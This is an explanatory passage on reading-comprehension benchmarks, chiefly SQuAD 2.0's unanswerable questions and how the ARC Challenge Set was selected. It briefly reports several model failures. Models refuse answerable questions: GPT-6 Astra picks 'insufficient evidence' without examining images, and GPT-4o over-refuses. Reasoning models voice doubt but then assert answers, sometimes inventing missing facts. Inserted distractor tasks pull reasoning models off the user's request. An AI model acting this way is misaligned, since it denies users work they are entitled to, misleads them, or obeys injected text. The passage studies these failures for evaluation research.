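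People use some of the same tricks, such as skimming a page for a date to answer a "when" question, which is half of Weissenborn's rule. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (2023) points out that test-takers can answer many questions in real language exams from general knowledge, without understanding the passage. In one example, a question about a charity, "sick children" is the obvious answer even without the passage. To prevent this, test designers give the questions to a few readers without the passage and remove those the readers can answer, a practice that *Readability Research* (2021) traces to 1984.

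Using a shortcut does not by itself show that a reader lacks understanding. Whether the reader still answers correctly when the shortcut leads to a wrong answer matters more. In Jia and Liang's test, people mostly noticed that the added sentence was about someone else, while the systems of 2017 were mostly misled by it.

### Distraction in newer models

Irrelevant text still causes trouble for some recent models. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers, on tasks such as reading several documents, solving mathematics problems and using software tools, with distracting material in the input. The researchers tried three remedies with two kinds of distracting material. Changing the instructions lowered the average score by 3 to 6%, and fine-tuning on examples lowered it by about 40%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for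 good results instead of having it copy examples, raised the score by 7 to 55%, depending on the version of the method and the kind of distraction.

*Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that leading reasoning models were easily distracted by tasks inserted into their input, and that training could teach models to ignore these tasks.

These experiments insert a task to test whether a model sticks to what the user wanted, whereas Jia and Liang's sentence about Jeff Dean tested whether a system could tell two similar statements apart. Qwen3-4B is also far smaller than the leading models of 2026. The results show that models newer than BiDAF can still be distracted, but they are weak evidence about whether a current top model would still confuse Jeff Dean with John Elway.

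## Questions the passage does not answer

The first SQuAD never required a system to check whether the paragraph supported its answer, because every question had an answer in the paragraph. Rajpurkar and colleagues thought this was one root cause of the word-matching and type-matching tricks. For SQuAD 2.0 (2018), they added 53,775 unanswerable questions, on which a system has to abstain by reporting that the paragraph gives no answer.

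### Two rules for the question writers

Anyone can make an unanswerable question by pairing a question with the wrong paragraph, but a system can often reject such a pair without reading closely. Rajpurkar and colleagues set two rules to prevent this.

An unanswerable question has to be relevant to the paragraph. An irrelevant one shares few words with the text, so a system could spot it by counting shared words.

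The paragraph also has to contain a plausible wrong answer of the type the question calls for. For "What company was founded in 1992?", the paragraph should mention some company. Otherwise a system could abstain just because it found no company.

Earlier collections did not fully meet these requirements. Of the unanswerable questions in a set that other researchers generated automatically in 2017, 65% had no plausible answer in the text. Less than a tenth of NewsQA's questions were marked unanswerable, and Rajpurkar and colleagues found that some of those had answers after all, while others asked for things like a summary of the article.

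For SQuAD 2.0, crowdworkers each took a whole article from the first SQuAD. For every paragraph, they saw the existing questions and wrote up to five unanswerable ones that mentioned people, places or things in the text. They then highlighted a plausible wrong answer to each. The instructions showed how to adapt an existing question, "What is decentralization according to the United Nations Development Programme?" Replacing the UN agency with "the local government", which the paragraph also mentions, makes the question unanswerable, and the original answer becomes the plausible wrong one.

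Rajpurkar and colleagues paid workers $10.50 an hour and suggested spending seven minutes on each paragraph. A worker who wrote all five questions in that time had 84 seconds for each, compared with 48 seconds for the first SQuAD, and earned about 25 cents a question. The researchers dropped the questions of anyone who had written 25 or fewer for an article, because many of these workers had misunderstood the task and given up.

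Unanswerable questions make up a third of the 130,319 training questions and about half of the development and test sets. In the test set, 4,332 of the 8,862 questions have no answer.

### What makes a question unanswerable

One of the paragraphs, from the article on the US Endangered Species Act, lists a 1929 act on migratory birds, a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. It adds that "these later laws" cost society little and met little opposition. A crowdworker asked, "Which laws faced significant opposition?"

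A system that matches words would pick the last sentence, because it contains both "laws" and "opposition", and would answer "later laws". This is the plausible answer that the crowdworker highlighted. But the word "little" gives the sentence the opposite meaning, and nothing else in the paragraph mentions a law that people opposed.

A second question about the same paragraph asks for the name of the 1937 treaty. The paragraph describes what the treaty did but does not name it. The plausible wrong answer is "Bald Eagle Protection Act", the name of a different law mentioned nearby.

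Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted 100 unanswerable questions from the development set by what made them impossible:

| Type | Share | What the paragraph contains | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation added or removed | 9% | Some hospital pharmacies outsource high-risk preparations | What types of pharmacy functions have never been outsourced? |
| Antonym | 20% | The extinction of the dinosaurs let rainforests spread | The extinction of what led to the decline of rainforests? |
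| Name, number or date swapped | 21% | A sea-level projection from the Third Assessment Report | What was the projection of sea level increases in the fourth assessment report? |
| Conflicts with something stated | 15% | BSkyB dropped a charge for subscribers with two or more premium channels | What service did BSkyB give away for free unconditionally? |
| Impossible condition | 4% | Union forces left Jacksonville, fought a battle, then returned and held the city | After what battle did Union forces leave Jacksonville for good? |
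| Other information the paragraph lacks | 24% | Researchers concluded in 2011 that *Y. pestis* caused the Black Death | Who discovered *Y. pestis*? |
| Answerable after all | 7% | | |

Antonyms and swaps account for 41% of the sample. Jia and Liang's rules made the same kinds of edits, so a program could have written some of these questions, but it would have had much more trouble with the rest. A system has to track the order of events across several sentences to reject the Jacksonville question.

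### When to abstain

Each system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested outputs probabilities for the possible answer spans and a probability that the question has no answer. It abstains when the no-answer probability exceeds a threshold. On an unanswerable question, abstaining scores 1 on both exact match and F1, and any answer scores 0.

The best threshold follows from this rule. Let p be the probability that a question has no answer, and let q be the system's average F1 when it answers a question that has one. Abstaining earns p on average, and answering earns (1 − p) × q. So the system should abstain when:

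p > q ÷ (1 + q)

If q is 0.86, the best tested system's score on the first SQuAD, the threshold is 0.46. But about a third of the training questions are unanswerable and about half of the test questions are, which doubles the odds that a question has no answer. A system that reports probabilities learned from the training data should therefore abstain when its probability of no answer exceeds about 0.30.

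For each system, Rajpurkar and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the development set. This did slightly better than taking the system's most probable prediction, and they suggest the reason may be that the training and test data had different proportions of unanswerable questions.

A program that always abstains scores 48.9 on the test, because 4,332 of the 8,862 questions have no answer in the passage. If the best of these systems answered every question, as it did on the first SQuAD, it would score only 43.9 overall, even with an F1 of 85.8 on the answerable questions.

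### Results in 2018

Rajpurkar and colleagues trained three existing systems on the new questions: BiDAF, DocQA, and DocQA with ELMo, all in versions that could abstain. The table compares their F1 on the new test with the scores of the same designs on the first SQuAD.

| | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.3 | 62.1 |
| DocQA | 81.0 | 62.3 |
| DocQA with ELMo | 85.8 | 66.3 |
| People | 91.2 | 89.5 |

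The best system trailed people by 23.2 points, compared with 5.4 on the first SQuAD, and its score was closer to that of always abstaining than to the human score. ELMo helped, but DocQA's 3.7-point lead over BiDAF on the old test had almost disappeared.

The new human score is also harder for machines to match than the old one. Crowdworkers saw answerable and unanswerable questions mixed together and had about a minute for each. Their score uses the majority choice among an average of 4.8 answers per question, rather than one person's answer. Some of the wider gap therefore comes from measuring people better, but most of it must come from the systems, whose scores fell by 15 to 20 points.

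To see whether the human-written unanswerable questions were worth paying for, the researchers replaced them with two kinds of automatic ones. One kind paired a question with a different paragraph from the same article, chosen because its wording was similar to the question's. The other used Jia and Liang's rules to edit a question. The researchers kept the answerable questions the same and retrained the systems each time. On the development set, DocQA with ELMo had an F1 of 83.0 with the mismatched paragraphs and 89.6 with the edited questions, but 67.6 with the crowdworkers' questions. This strongly supports using human-written questions, at least for testing the systems of 2018.

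The plausible answers also misled people in much the same way as they misled systems. When DocQA with ELMo wrongly answered an unanswerable question in the development set, its answer exactly matched the highlighted plausible answer 54.9% of the time. When people made the same mistake, their answers matched it 46.4% of the time.

### Ten months to the human score

The scores on Stanford's hidden test set rose quickly. These are the main steps on the leaderboard that Stanford keeps for SQuAD 2.0:

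| Date | System | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May 2018 | DocQA with ELMo | 63.37 | 66.25 |
| 13 September 2018 | nlnet, Microsoft | 74.27 | 77.05 |
| 8 November 2018 | BERT, Google | 80.01 | 83.06 |
| 15 March 2019 | BERT-based ensemble, Layer 6 AI | 86.73 | 89.29 |
| | **Crowdworkers** | **86.83** | **89.45** |
| 20 March 2019 | BERT-based ensemble, Harbin Institute of Technology and iFLYTEK | 87.15 | 89.47 |
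| 26 July 2019 | UPM, anonymous | 87.19 | 89.93 |
| 18 September 2019 | ALBERT (ensemble), Google and TTIC | 89.73 | 92.22 |
| 4 June 2021 | IE-Net (ensemble), Ricoh | 90.94 | 93.21 |

On SQuAD 2.0, an ensemble passed both human scores less than ten months after the first entries, though its lead on F1 was only 0.02 points, or about two questions. On the first SQuAD, systems took 19 months to pass the human score on exact match and 27 months on F1. Facebook's RoBERTa was nearly the first single model to pass both human scores on SQuAD 2.0. On 20 July 2019 it was ahead on F1 but one question short on exact match, and UPM passed both six days later.

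Much of the improvement came from pretraining. BERT scored six F1 points higher than nlnet, and nearly every later entry near the top used BERT or a similar pretrained network. Many teams also added a verifier, a component that checks whether the question has an answer. The test was built to resist the shortcuts of 2017, but a new generation of networks was scoring highly on it within a year.

### Wrong labels

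Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 100 questions labeled unanswerable and found that the paragraph did answer seven of them. If the same share holds for the test set, about 300 of its 4,332 questions with that label are mislabeled, or 3.4% of the whole test. A reader who answers those questions correctly gets no credit for them.

With a sample of only 100, the true share of wrong labels could reasonably be anywhere from 3 to 14% of the group sampled, or about 1.5 to 7% of the whole test. The top F1 of 93.2 leaves 6.8 points to gain, and wrong labels could account for about half of that gap or nearly all of it. Disagreements about where an answer starts and ends account for some of it too, so a gain above about 93 is weak evidence of better reading.

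### Other kinds of unanswerable question

A system that has learned to check whether a text supports an answer should be able to do so on other texts. In *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021) tested this by training a large BERT model on SQuAD 2.0, then giving it single sentences and asking very simple questions about when or where an event had happened. The sentences came from an existing collection that labels events, and the researchers edited many of them by hand.

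Some of the questions had a tempting wrong answer. For example, the sentence "She went to Mexico after she lost her seat in the 1997 election" does not include the place where she lost, but a reader might answer "Mexico". Other questions had no tempting answer. "He was arrested for his crimes" contains no date, so it should be easy to see that "When was the arrest?" cannot be answered.

BERT abstained on 78.4% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0's development set. On the new unanswerable questions, it abstained on 20.8% of those with a tempting answer and 28.5% of those without one. Its F1 on answerable questions also fell, but much less, from 83.5 to 62.4.

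BERT did surprisingly badly on questions for which the text contained no candidate answer. One possible reason is the rule that every SQuAD 2.0 paragraph should contain a plausible answer. The rule made the test harder, but it also left systems with few training examples in which the text had nothing of the right type. Sulem and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They found a partial remedy. Before training BERT on SQuAD 2.0, they trained it on about 393,000 sentence pairs that people had labelled according to whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. BERT then abstained on 75.6% of the easy new questions and 46.4% of the tempting ones. When they merged "follows" and "neither" into one label, BERT improved much less. Learning to recognize that a text leaves something open therefore seems to have helped, but the model still answered more than half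 of the tempting questions. These results cover one model and about 500 unanswerable questions, though the drop is too large to be due to chance.

Another test uses questions from people who wanted to know the answers. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, compared SQuAD 2.0 with Natural Questions, which uses Google queries, and TyDi QA, which has questions by native speakers of 11 languages. They measured how often a system could tell whether the text answered a question. They also trained a BERT model on the questions alone.

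| Correct answerable-or-not judgments | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the more common label | 50.0% | 58.9% | 58.2% |
| Model that sees only the question | 63.0% | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Model that sees the question and the text | 94.1% | 82.5% | 79.4% |
| Agreement between two people | not measured | 78.9% | 86.9% |

Access to the text raised accuracy by 31 points on SQuAD 2.0, but by only about 10 on Natural Questions and TyDi QA. The three results are not directly comparable, because each test used a different system and the one for TyDi QA was a basic model. The texts in the other two tests were also longer than those in SQuAD 2.0, averaging 131 paragraphs per question in Natural Questions.

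Some of the difficulty comes from the questions themselves. Two people agree on a label in Natural Questions only 78.9% of the time, less often than the system agrees with the reference label. Asai and Choi examined 450 of its unanswerable questions and judged 38% too vague or badly formed to answer. Another 25% asked for a simple fact that was on a different page or, in a few cases, nowhere they could find. In 8%, the annotators had missed an answer that was on the page. On TyDi QA, people agree with each other much more often than the system agrees with the reference label, so the system had room to improve.

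Only 3% of the unanswerable Google queries had false premises. One person asked which Harry Potter film came out in 2008, but none did because the studio had moved the sixth film to 2009. The system gave the wrong verdict on only two of the 14 false-premise questions, a sample too small to support any conclusion. SQuAD 2.0 also contains false premises. For example, "Which laws faced significant opposition?" implies that some laws did.

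Word matching still caused errors. Given the query "who sang the song angel of my life" and a page about Billy Joel's song "My Life", the system confidently answered "Billy Joel".

### Current models with a text in front of them

Today's general-purpose models write their answers and have no separate no-answer probability for a researcher to tune. Researchers usually tell them in the prompt what to return when the passage does not contain the answer. In an earlier study that used this method, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored 18.1 on exact match on SQuAD 2.0, far below what it would have scored by always abstaining.

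In *SAGE-QA*, Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026) ran newer models on 10,000 questions from the SQuAD 2.0 development set, about half of them unanswerable. They also fine-tuned some open models on 87,000 SQuAD 2.0 training questions.

| Model | Unanswerable questions it answered | Answerable questions it declined | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5% | 3.3% | 85.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3% | 3.4% | 86.7 |
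| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.9% | 2.4% | 71.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 39.8% | 2.2% | 66.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.1% | 2.1% | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B after fine-tuning | 5.4% | not reported | 94.2 |

The two commercial models, from Anthropic and Google, scored about as well as the crowdworkers, who got 86.3 on the full development set. Both companies have since released stronger models.

Sekharan and colleagues then had another model, GPT-6 Luna, check the answers Claude and Gemini gave to unanswerable questions. They gave it the passage, the question and the answer, but not the label. It accepted 385 of Claude's 426 answers and 517 of Gemini's 564 as complete and supported by the passage.

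If those verdicts are right, at least 7.7% of the questions labeled unanswerable do have an answer, based on Claude's responses, or 10.3% based on Gemini's. Both figures are consistent with the 7 in 100 that Rajpurkar and colleagues found by hand in 2018. Claude would then have wrongly answered about 40 of the 5,010 questions rather than 426. But a judge model can accept the same plausible but wrong answer as the model it is judging, and nobody checked its verdicts by hand. The agreement with the 2018 sample makes widespread label errors more likely but does not prove them.

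The fine-tuned Llama model's score of 94.2 needs checking for the same reason. The model answered only 5.4% of the questions labeled unanswerable. If 7% of those questions have answers, it must have abstained on some it should have answered, which could happen if fine-tuning had taught it which questions crowdworkers tend to label unanswerable. The development set has also been public for years, so a model may have seen the questions before. The Llama model's score is higher than any on Stanford's leaderboard, but the leaderboard uses a hidden test set.

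SQuAD 2.0 is also close to a yes-or-no test of abstention. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, asked models to give the reason as well. They took 100 questions from Natural Questions that all the leading models in their study answered correctly, and had language models damage the question or the passage in one of six ways:

- The wording is ambiguous, as when "bat" could be an animal or a piece of sports equipment.
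- Two statements conflict, such as two different revenue figures.
- The needed fact is missing.
- The question has a false premise, such as asking about a company's nonexistent "Mars division".
- The question asks for a different level of detail, such as a city's average income when the passage gives two people's salaries.
- The question asks for an opinion that facts cannot settle.

The model was supposed to answer the mild versions anyway. With one passage, Claude Sonnet 4 did best, correctly refusing 73.0% of the time. With several documents, DeepSeek-R1 did best at 47.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 got 36.1%.

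These percentages understate how often the models detected a problem, because a refusal counts as correct only if it identifies the right kind of defect, and many models mislabeled other defects as missing information. All the models did well on missing information, the defect most like those in SQuAD 2.0, but nearly all of them failed on the level-of-detail questions. Refusals and answers need separate scores. GPT-4o, for example, failed to refuse only 4.3% of the time but refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered.

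The newest models can also be too cautious. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests whether models can work out changes in land use from satellite images, and it always offers "insufficient evidence" as an answer. On the 12 questions where that was correct, ten models each chose it in at least 30 of 36 runs (three per question). But GPT-6 Astra also wrongly chose it in 38.8% of runs on questions that asked it to recognize something in the images, usually after two or three tool calls and mostly without looking at an image. Twelve questions is a small sample, but the results cover models from late 2026, and the models are again given the evidence, though as images.

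### Tests of recalled facts

Abstaining means something different on tests that provide no passage. On SQuAD 2.0, a model should abstain on "Who discovered *Y. pestis*?" because the passage does not give the answer, even if the model learned in training that it was Alexandre Yersin. On a test of recalled facts, the right response depends on the model, which should answer if it learned the answer in training and otherwise abstain. A good score on one kind of test therefore does not guarantee a good score on the other.

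AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the AI-testing firm Artificial Analysis, is of this second type. It measures how often a model guesses on the questions it cannot answer correctly, which is different from what the 8.5% and 11.3% from SQuAD 2.0 measure.

Some datasets try to test reading and memory separately. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) describes RepLiQA, a test whose passages people wrote for the purpose and which do not appear on the web, so a model cannot answer from memory. *PhantomBench* (2026) uses no passages, and its questions are about concepts that do not exist. It reports that a model's behavior on these invented concepts reliably predicts its behavior on rare real ones.

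An earlier paper, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023), tested how well models and people recognize questions that nobody can answer, such as whether humans are alone in the universe. GPT-4 scored 75.5, and two volunteers averaged 84.9. Both scores come from 100 questions, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, some for reading and others for recall. Each model's average mixes the two, so the breakdown by question type is more useful. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 79% of questions with no known answer, 69% of those where the supplied text lacked necessary information (the group that includes SQuAD 2.0), and 53% of those with a false premise. Another model judged whether each response counted as abstaining, and it agreed with people 88% of the time,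 so small differences in these rates mean little.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models trained to reason at length before answering abstained less often than the models they were built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill abstained on 46% of the questions that called for it, compared with 66% for Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 abstained on 43%, compared with 71% for Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their working but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports something similar for unsolvable problems, where the models' internal states reflected whether a problem could be solved but their answers often did not.

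Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the cause is the training reward, because models are rewarded for correct final answers but not for expressing doubt. That is plausible, and the two before-and-after pairs are good evidence that this kind of training can reduce abstention, though it need not always do so. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, abstained about as often as GPT-4o overall and did better on two of the false-premise datasets. All of these models date from early 2025 or before. Instructing models when to decline raised abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models, with little increase in unnecessary refusals.

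## How ARC's science questions were chosen and why simple methods failed

ARC questions come without a passage, so most systems in 2018 searched millions of sentences from the web for the facts. AI2 used two simple programs to pick out the Challenge Set. One also searched web text, looking for a sentence that stated the answer, and the other measured which words tend to appear near each other.

### Where the questions came from

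Most examination boards release only a few practice tests, so Clark and colleagues spent several months looking for questions they could publish. They kept only questions without diagrams, from exams for grades 3 to 9. Of the 7,787 questions, 5,128 came from one partner that AI2 does not name, 632 from the Massachusetts state exams and 525 from New York's Regents exams. Most of the rest came from other American states. More than 99% of the questions have four options, and the others have three or five.

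AI2 already knew that simple methods could do well on school science exams. *Combining Retrieval, Statistics, and Inference to Answer Elementary Science Questions* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that used text search, word statistics and some simple inference to score 71.3% on six years of multiple-choice questions from New York's fourth-grade science exam.

If a program can answer most of a benchmark's questions by finding a similar sentence, small improvements in search raise the average score, and researchers can mistake the gain for progress on the hard questions. The ARC group therefore used the search and word-statistics parts of the 2016 system to divide the questions.

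### The two solvers

The first program, the retrieval solver, works like this:

1. It joins the question to one of the answer options and sends the words to a search engine.
2. The search engine ranks the sentences in a collection of web text containing about 50 billion words.
3. The solver takes the highest-ranked sentence that shares at least one word with the question and at least one with the option, ignoring very common words. The search engine's score for that sentence becomes the option's score.
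4. It does the same for the other options and picks the one with the highest score.

The second program, the co-occurrence solver, does not look for a sentence. It uses the same web text to calculate how strongly the words of the question are associated with the words of each option. Its measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that x and y appear together within a ten-word window, and p(x) × p(y) is what that probability would be if they occurred independently. A PMI of zero means the two appear together as often as chance predicts, and a high PMI means they do so much more often.

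Suppose that in a million stretches of ten words, "barometer" appears in 100 and "pressure" in 1,000. If the words were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.1 stretches on average. If they actually appear together in 40, the ratio is 400 and its natural logarithm is 6.0. If "speed" is as common as "pressure" but appears with "barometer" only once, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is 2.3. (These counts are invented.)

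The solver does this for single words and for groups of two or three. It pairs every word or group in the question with every word or group in each answer option, averages the PMI values for each option, and picks the option with the highest average.

The 2,590 questions that both solvers failed on became the Challenge Set, and the other 5,197 became the Easy Set. AI2 counted a tie between the right answer and a wrong one as a failure, so the solvers score 1.0% and 2.0% on the Challenge Set instead of zero.

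On the Easy Set's test questions, the retrieval solver scored 74.5% and the co-occurrence solver 77.8%. Since at least one of them was right on every Easy question, both were right on about 52%, leaving out ties. Nearly half of the Easy questions are therefore in the set because just one of the solvers answered them correctly.

The split between the Challenge Set and the Easy Set has little to do with the students' grade level. Grade 8 supplies 41% of the questions in both sets, and grades 3 to 5 supply 32% of the Challenge Set and 36% of the Easy Set. Grade is only a rough guide to difficulty, because every exam mixes easy and hard questions, but the grades would probably differ more if the Challenge Set were simply the questions that children find harder.

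### A barometer and a mineral

ARC's Easy Set includes the question "Which property of air does a barometer measure?", with the options speed, pressure, humidity and temperature. When the retrieval solver searches with "pressure", it finds "Air pressure is measured with a barometer" and several similar sentences. The web text has no such sentences for the wrong options, presumably because they would be false. The co-occurrence solver also answers correctly, since "barometer" and "pressure" appear together unusually often, as do "air" and "pressure". A correct answer from either solver would have been enough to put the question in the Easy Set rather than the Challenge Set.

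The retrieval and co-occurrence solvers both failed on a question asking which property of a mineral you can determine just by looking at it. The answer is luster, but no sentence on the web states this, so the retrieval solver could only match sentences that shared some of the question's words. A sentence about measuring a mineral's hardness would share as many as one about luster. The co-occurrence solver failed because two wrong options, "hardness" and "mass", appear unusually often near "mineral".

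The retrieval solver can use only text that states the answer in nearly the same words as the question. People rarely write that you can see a mineral's luster by looking at it, because anyone who knows the word already knows this.

### The scores in 2018

Clark and colleagues then tested existing systems on both sets. TableILP and TupleInference search for the best chain of links between a question and an option. TableILP finds its links in tables of science facts, and TupleInference in short statements extracted from retrieved sentences. DecompAttn and DGEM are neural networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and DGEM-OpenIE is a version of DGEM without proprietary software. BiDAF picked a span from the retrieved sentences, as it did on SQuAD, and its answer was the option that overlapped most with that span. The researchers also reran the retrieval solver on a different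 collection of text, the ARC Corpus.

| System | Challenge Set | Easy Set |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval solver, with the ARC Corpus | 20.26 | 62.55 |
| TupleInference | 23.83 | 60.81 |
| DecompAttn | 24.34 | 58.27 |
| Random guessing | 25.02 | 25.02 |
| DGEM-OpenIE | 26.41 | 57.45 |
| BiDAF | 26.54 | 50.11 |
| TableILP | 26.97 | 36.15 |
| DGEM | 27.11 | 58.97 |

The Challenge Set has 1,172 test questions, so a guesser's score varies by chance. The 95% margin is:

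1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 1,172) = 0.025, or 2.5 points

No system scored significantly above chance. A system needed more than about 27.5% to be confidently distinguished from guessing. DGEM, the best system, got the equivalent of 318 questions right, compared with the 293 expected from guessing.

These scores also support the decision to split the questions. If AI2 had reported one score for all of ARC, the plain retrieval solver would have scored 48.6%, level with TupleInference and slightly ahead of every neural network. The combined figure would have hidden that none of the solvers could do the harder third of the test.

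The retrieval solver's score of 20.26 is below chance. Clark and colleagues think the two text collections probably share some misleading sentences, which would lead the solver to the same wrong options with both.

Most of the other systems have a similar handicap. All except TableILP start with a simple search for relevant sentences and differ only in how they use the results. AI2 chose the Challenge questions because this kind of search fails on them, so unsurprisingly these systems failed too. The neural networks may never have received any useful sentences.

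### Answers spread over several sentences

AI2 had built the ARC Corpus to make sure the relevant facts were available. The researchers wrote about 100 templates for search queries, covering 80 topics in American elementary and middle school science. For astronomy, they combined two templates with 360 terms to make 720 queries. They sent the queries to a major search engine, kept the text of the top results, and split it into sentences. Adding dictionary definitions and some simple encyclopedia articles brought the corpus to 14 million sentences.

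After informally checking a random sample of questions, Clark and colleagues estimated that the corpus mentions knowledge relevant to about 95% of the Challenge Set. A corpus can mention relevant knowledge without containing the answer, but later work sometimes overstates the figure. For example, *Answering Science Exam Questions Using Query Reformulation with Background Knowledge* (Musa, Wang and colleagues, 2018) cites it as the share of questions whose answers are in the corpus.

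The relevant knowledge is usually in pieces. One Challenge question asks how the mass and weight of a rocket will be affected once it escapes Earth's gravitational pull. The correct option is that the mass will stay the same but the weight will change. The corpus has nothing about this rocket, but it does contain sentences from which a reader could work out the answer:

1. One sentence says that weight is a force that gravity causes, and that a brick therefore weighs much more near Earth than in deep space. The rocket has left Earth's gravity, so its weight must change.
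2. Another says that a person who went to the Moon would have a different weight but the same mass. The rocket has also left Earth, so its mass should stay the same too.

The reader also has to see that what is true of a brick and a person is true of a rocket. This is obvious to people, so the corpus may not state it.

The options make the question even harder for a program that matches words. The correct one is "The mass will stay the same, but the weight will change", and one of the wrong ones is "The mass will change, but the weight will stay the same". They contain the same words in a different order, so a search engine that ignores word order has to give both the same score.

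In the rocket question, the important words are at least in the question. In the next example, the word that connects the facts is missing from both the question and the options. It asks which factor will prompt an animal's fight-or-flight response, and the options are population size, competition for food, seasonal temperatures and protection of the environment. The correct answer is competition for food. Few sentences in the corpus connect the two directly, but some connect each of them to a threat:

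1. Competition can be a threat. One sentence lists competition with livestock for grazing ground among the things that threaten the markhor, a wild goat.
2. Threats set off the response. Another sentence says that a reptile facing a threat goes "into fight or flight mode".

A search for the question plus "competition for food" does not specifically favor sentences about threats. The best matches will repeat many of the query's words, and each of these two sentences repeats only a few.

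The chain is also loose because the word "threat" links the two sentences but means something different in each. Livestock threaten the markhor's survival as a species, while the reptile's threat is something about to attack it. A sentence about cold winters threatening some bird would support "seasonal temperatures" in the same way, so a system that followed shared words from sentence to sentence could find support for several of the options.

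Other questions also need evidence against the wrong options. One asks what distinguishes fungi from other eukaryotes, the group that includes plants and animals. The answer is that fungi obtain nutrients by absorption, and reaching it requires combining sentences from the corpus. According to the corpus, fungi absorb nutrients and animals ingest their food, so absorption sets fungi apart from animals. It also includes the fact that some fungi have many cells, which rules out the option that fungi are unicellular.

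The neural networks had almost no way to combine facts like these because of how their sentences were chosen and scored. To choose sentences for DecompAttn and DGEM, the researchers turned the question and each option into a statement. Their simple rules could produce garbled statements, such as "One many times does Earth rotate on its axis in one day" from "How many times does Earth rotate on its axis in one day?" They searched the corpus with each option and dropped long sentences, sentences containing a negation, and sentences that did not contain the answer option. They kept the eight best matches across all the options. The network scored each sentence separately, and each option received the score of its best sentence.

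The sentence about the reptile contains none of the words in "competition for food", so this procedure would have discarded it. Even if it had been kept, the network would not have considered it together with the sentence about the markhor. BiDAF received its sentences joined into one paragraph, but they came from the same search, so it could not have chained two facts when the search had removed one.

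### Giving the reader better sentences

If poor search results cause the low scores, better sentences should raise them. Boratko, Padigela and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts and IBM tested this in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset* (2018). Ten people labelled 192 Challenge questions and could search the ARC Corpus as they worked. They found that the standard search results were often irrelevant, but that rewording the query helped a great deal. For one question, an annotator searched for "metals are solid at room temperatures" and found two sentences that together gave the answer.

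The group then gave 47 of the questions to DrQA, a pretrained system that, like BiDAF, answers by selecting a span. DrQA got 7 right (15%) with the sentences from the standard search and 27 right (57%) with the sentences that people had marked as relevant. The network was the same both times, so the improvement came entirely from the sentences.

This is a large effect, and 47 questions are enough to show that it is real, but it probably overstates what a better search engine could do. *An Interface for Annotating Science Questions* (Boratko, Padigela and colleagues, 2018) describes the screen that the annotators used. They could click on an option to see whether it was correct, and the click also ran a search for that option. Someone who knows the answer can look for sentences that support it, which a search engine cannot do. The 47 questions may also have been the ones for which people found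 something useful. Even with sentences that a person considered relevant, DrQA missed 20 of the 47 questions.

Automatic improvements have gained much less. Musa and colleagues trained a program to reduce each question to its important words before searching. One question asks how heat reached the spoon Emily used to stir her tea, and the answer is conduction. One version of the program kept "tea", "heat" and "transferred", which should lead to text about physics, but another kept "tea", "stirred" and "spoon", which might lead to advice on making tea. *Alignment over Heterogeneous Embeddings for Question Answering* (Yadav, Bethard and Surdeanu, 2019) lists the whole system's score on the Challenge Set as 33.2%. That is clearly better than guessing, but the system also used a different neural network to judge the sentences, so the new queries may not account for all of the gain.

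Another approach is to choose sentences as a group. In *Quick and (not so) Dirty* (Yadav, Bethard and Surdeanu, 2019), the example is a question about which organ system the esophagus, liver, pancreas, small intestine and colon belong to. The two top results of an ordinary search both list digestive organs, and the second mostly repeats the first. Neither mentions the esophagus or the colon. The method therefore takes the 20 best search results, forms groups of them, and scores each group:

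score = R ÷ (1 + O) × (1 + A) × (1 + Q)

R is the average search score of the sentences, and O is how much their words overlap. A and Q measure how many of the words in the answer option and in the question the group covers, with rare words counting for more. A group scores well if its sentences are relevant, differ from one another, and together cover the whole question.

This rule suits the fight-or-flight question, because the sentence about the markhor covers "competition" and the one about the reptile covers "fight or flight", but both would still have to be among the first 20 results. A BERT model given the chosen sentences scored 56.8% on all of ARC and 41.2% on the Challenge Set. Its ARC score was 2.9 points higher than with the top-ranked sentences and 9.2 points higher than with no sentences. But the model scored ARC sentences one at a time and averaged the results, so it could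 not combine two facts even when the search had found both.

### Does failing the filter mean that a question needs reasoning?

Clark and colleagues say that their filter for the Challenge Set only approximately identifies hard questions, and several results suggest that the approximation is rather rough. The questions in the set therefore don't necessarily need reasoning, though ARC's full name, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, may imply that they do.

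Whether a question went into the Easy Set or the Challenge Set depended partly on the text the retrieval solver searched. When the solver searched the ARC Corpus instead of the original web text, it scored 20.26% on the Challenge Set. If AI2 had used that corpus for the filter, about a fifth of the Challenge questions would have gone into the Easy Set and some Easy questions would have moved into the Challenge Set, even though the questions would have needed the same reasoning.

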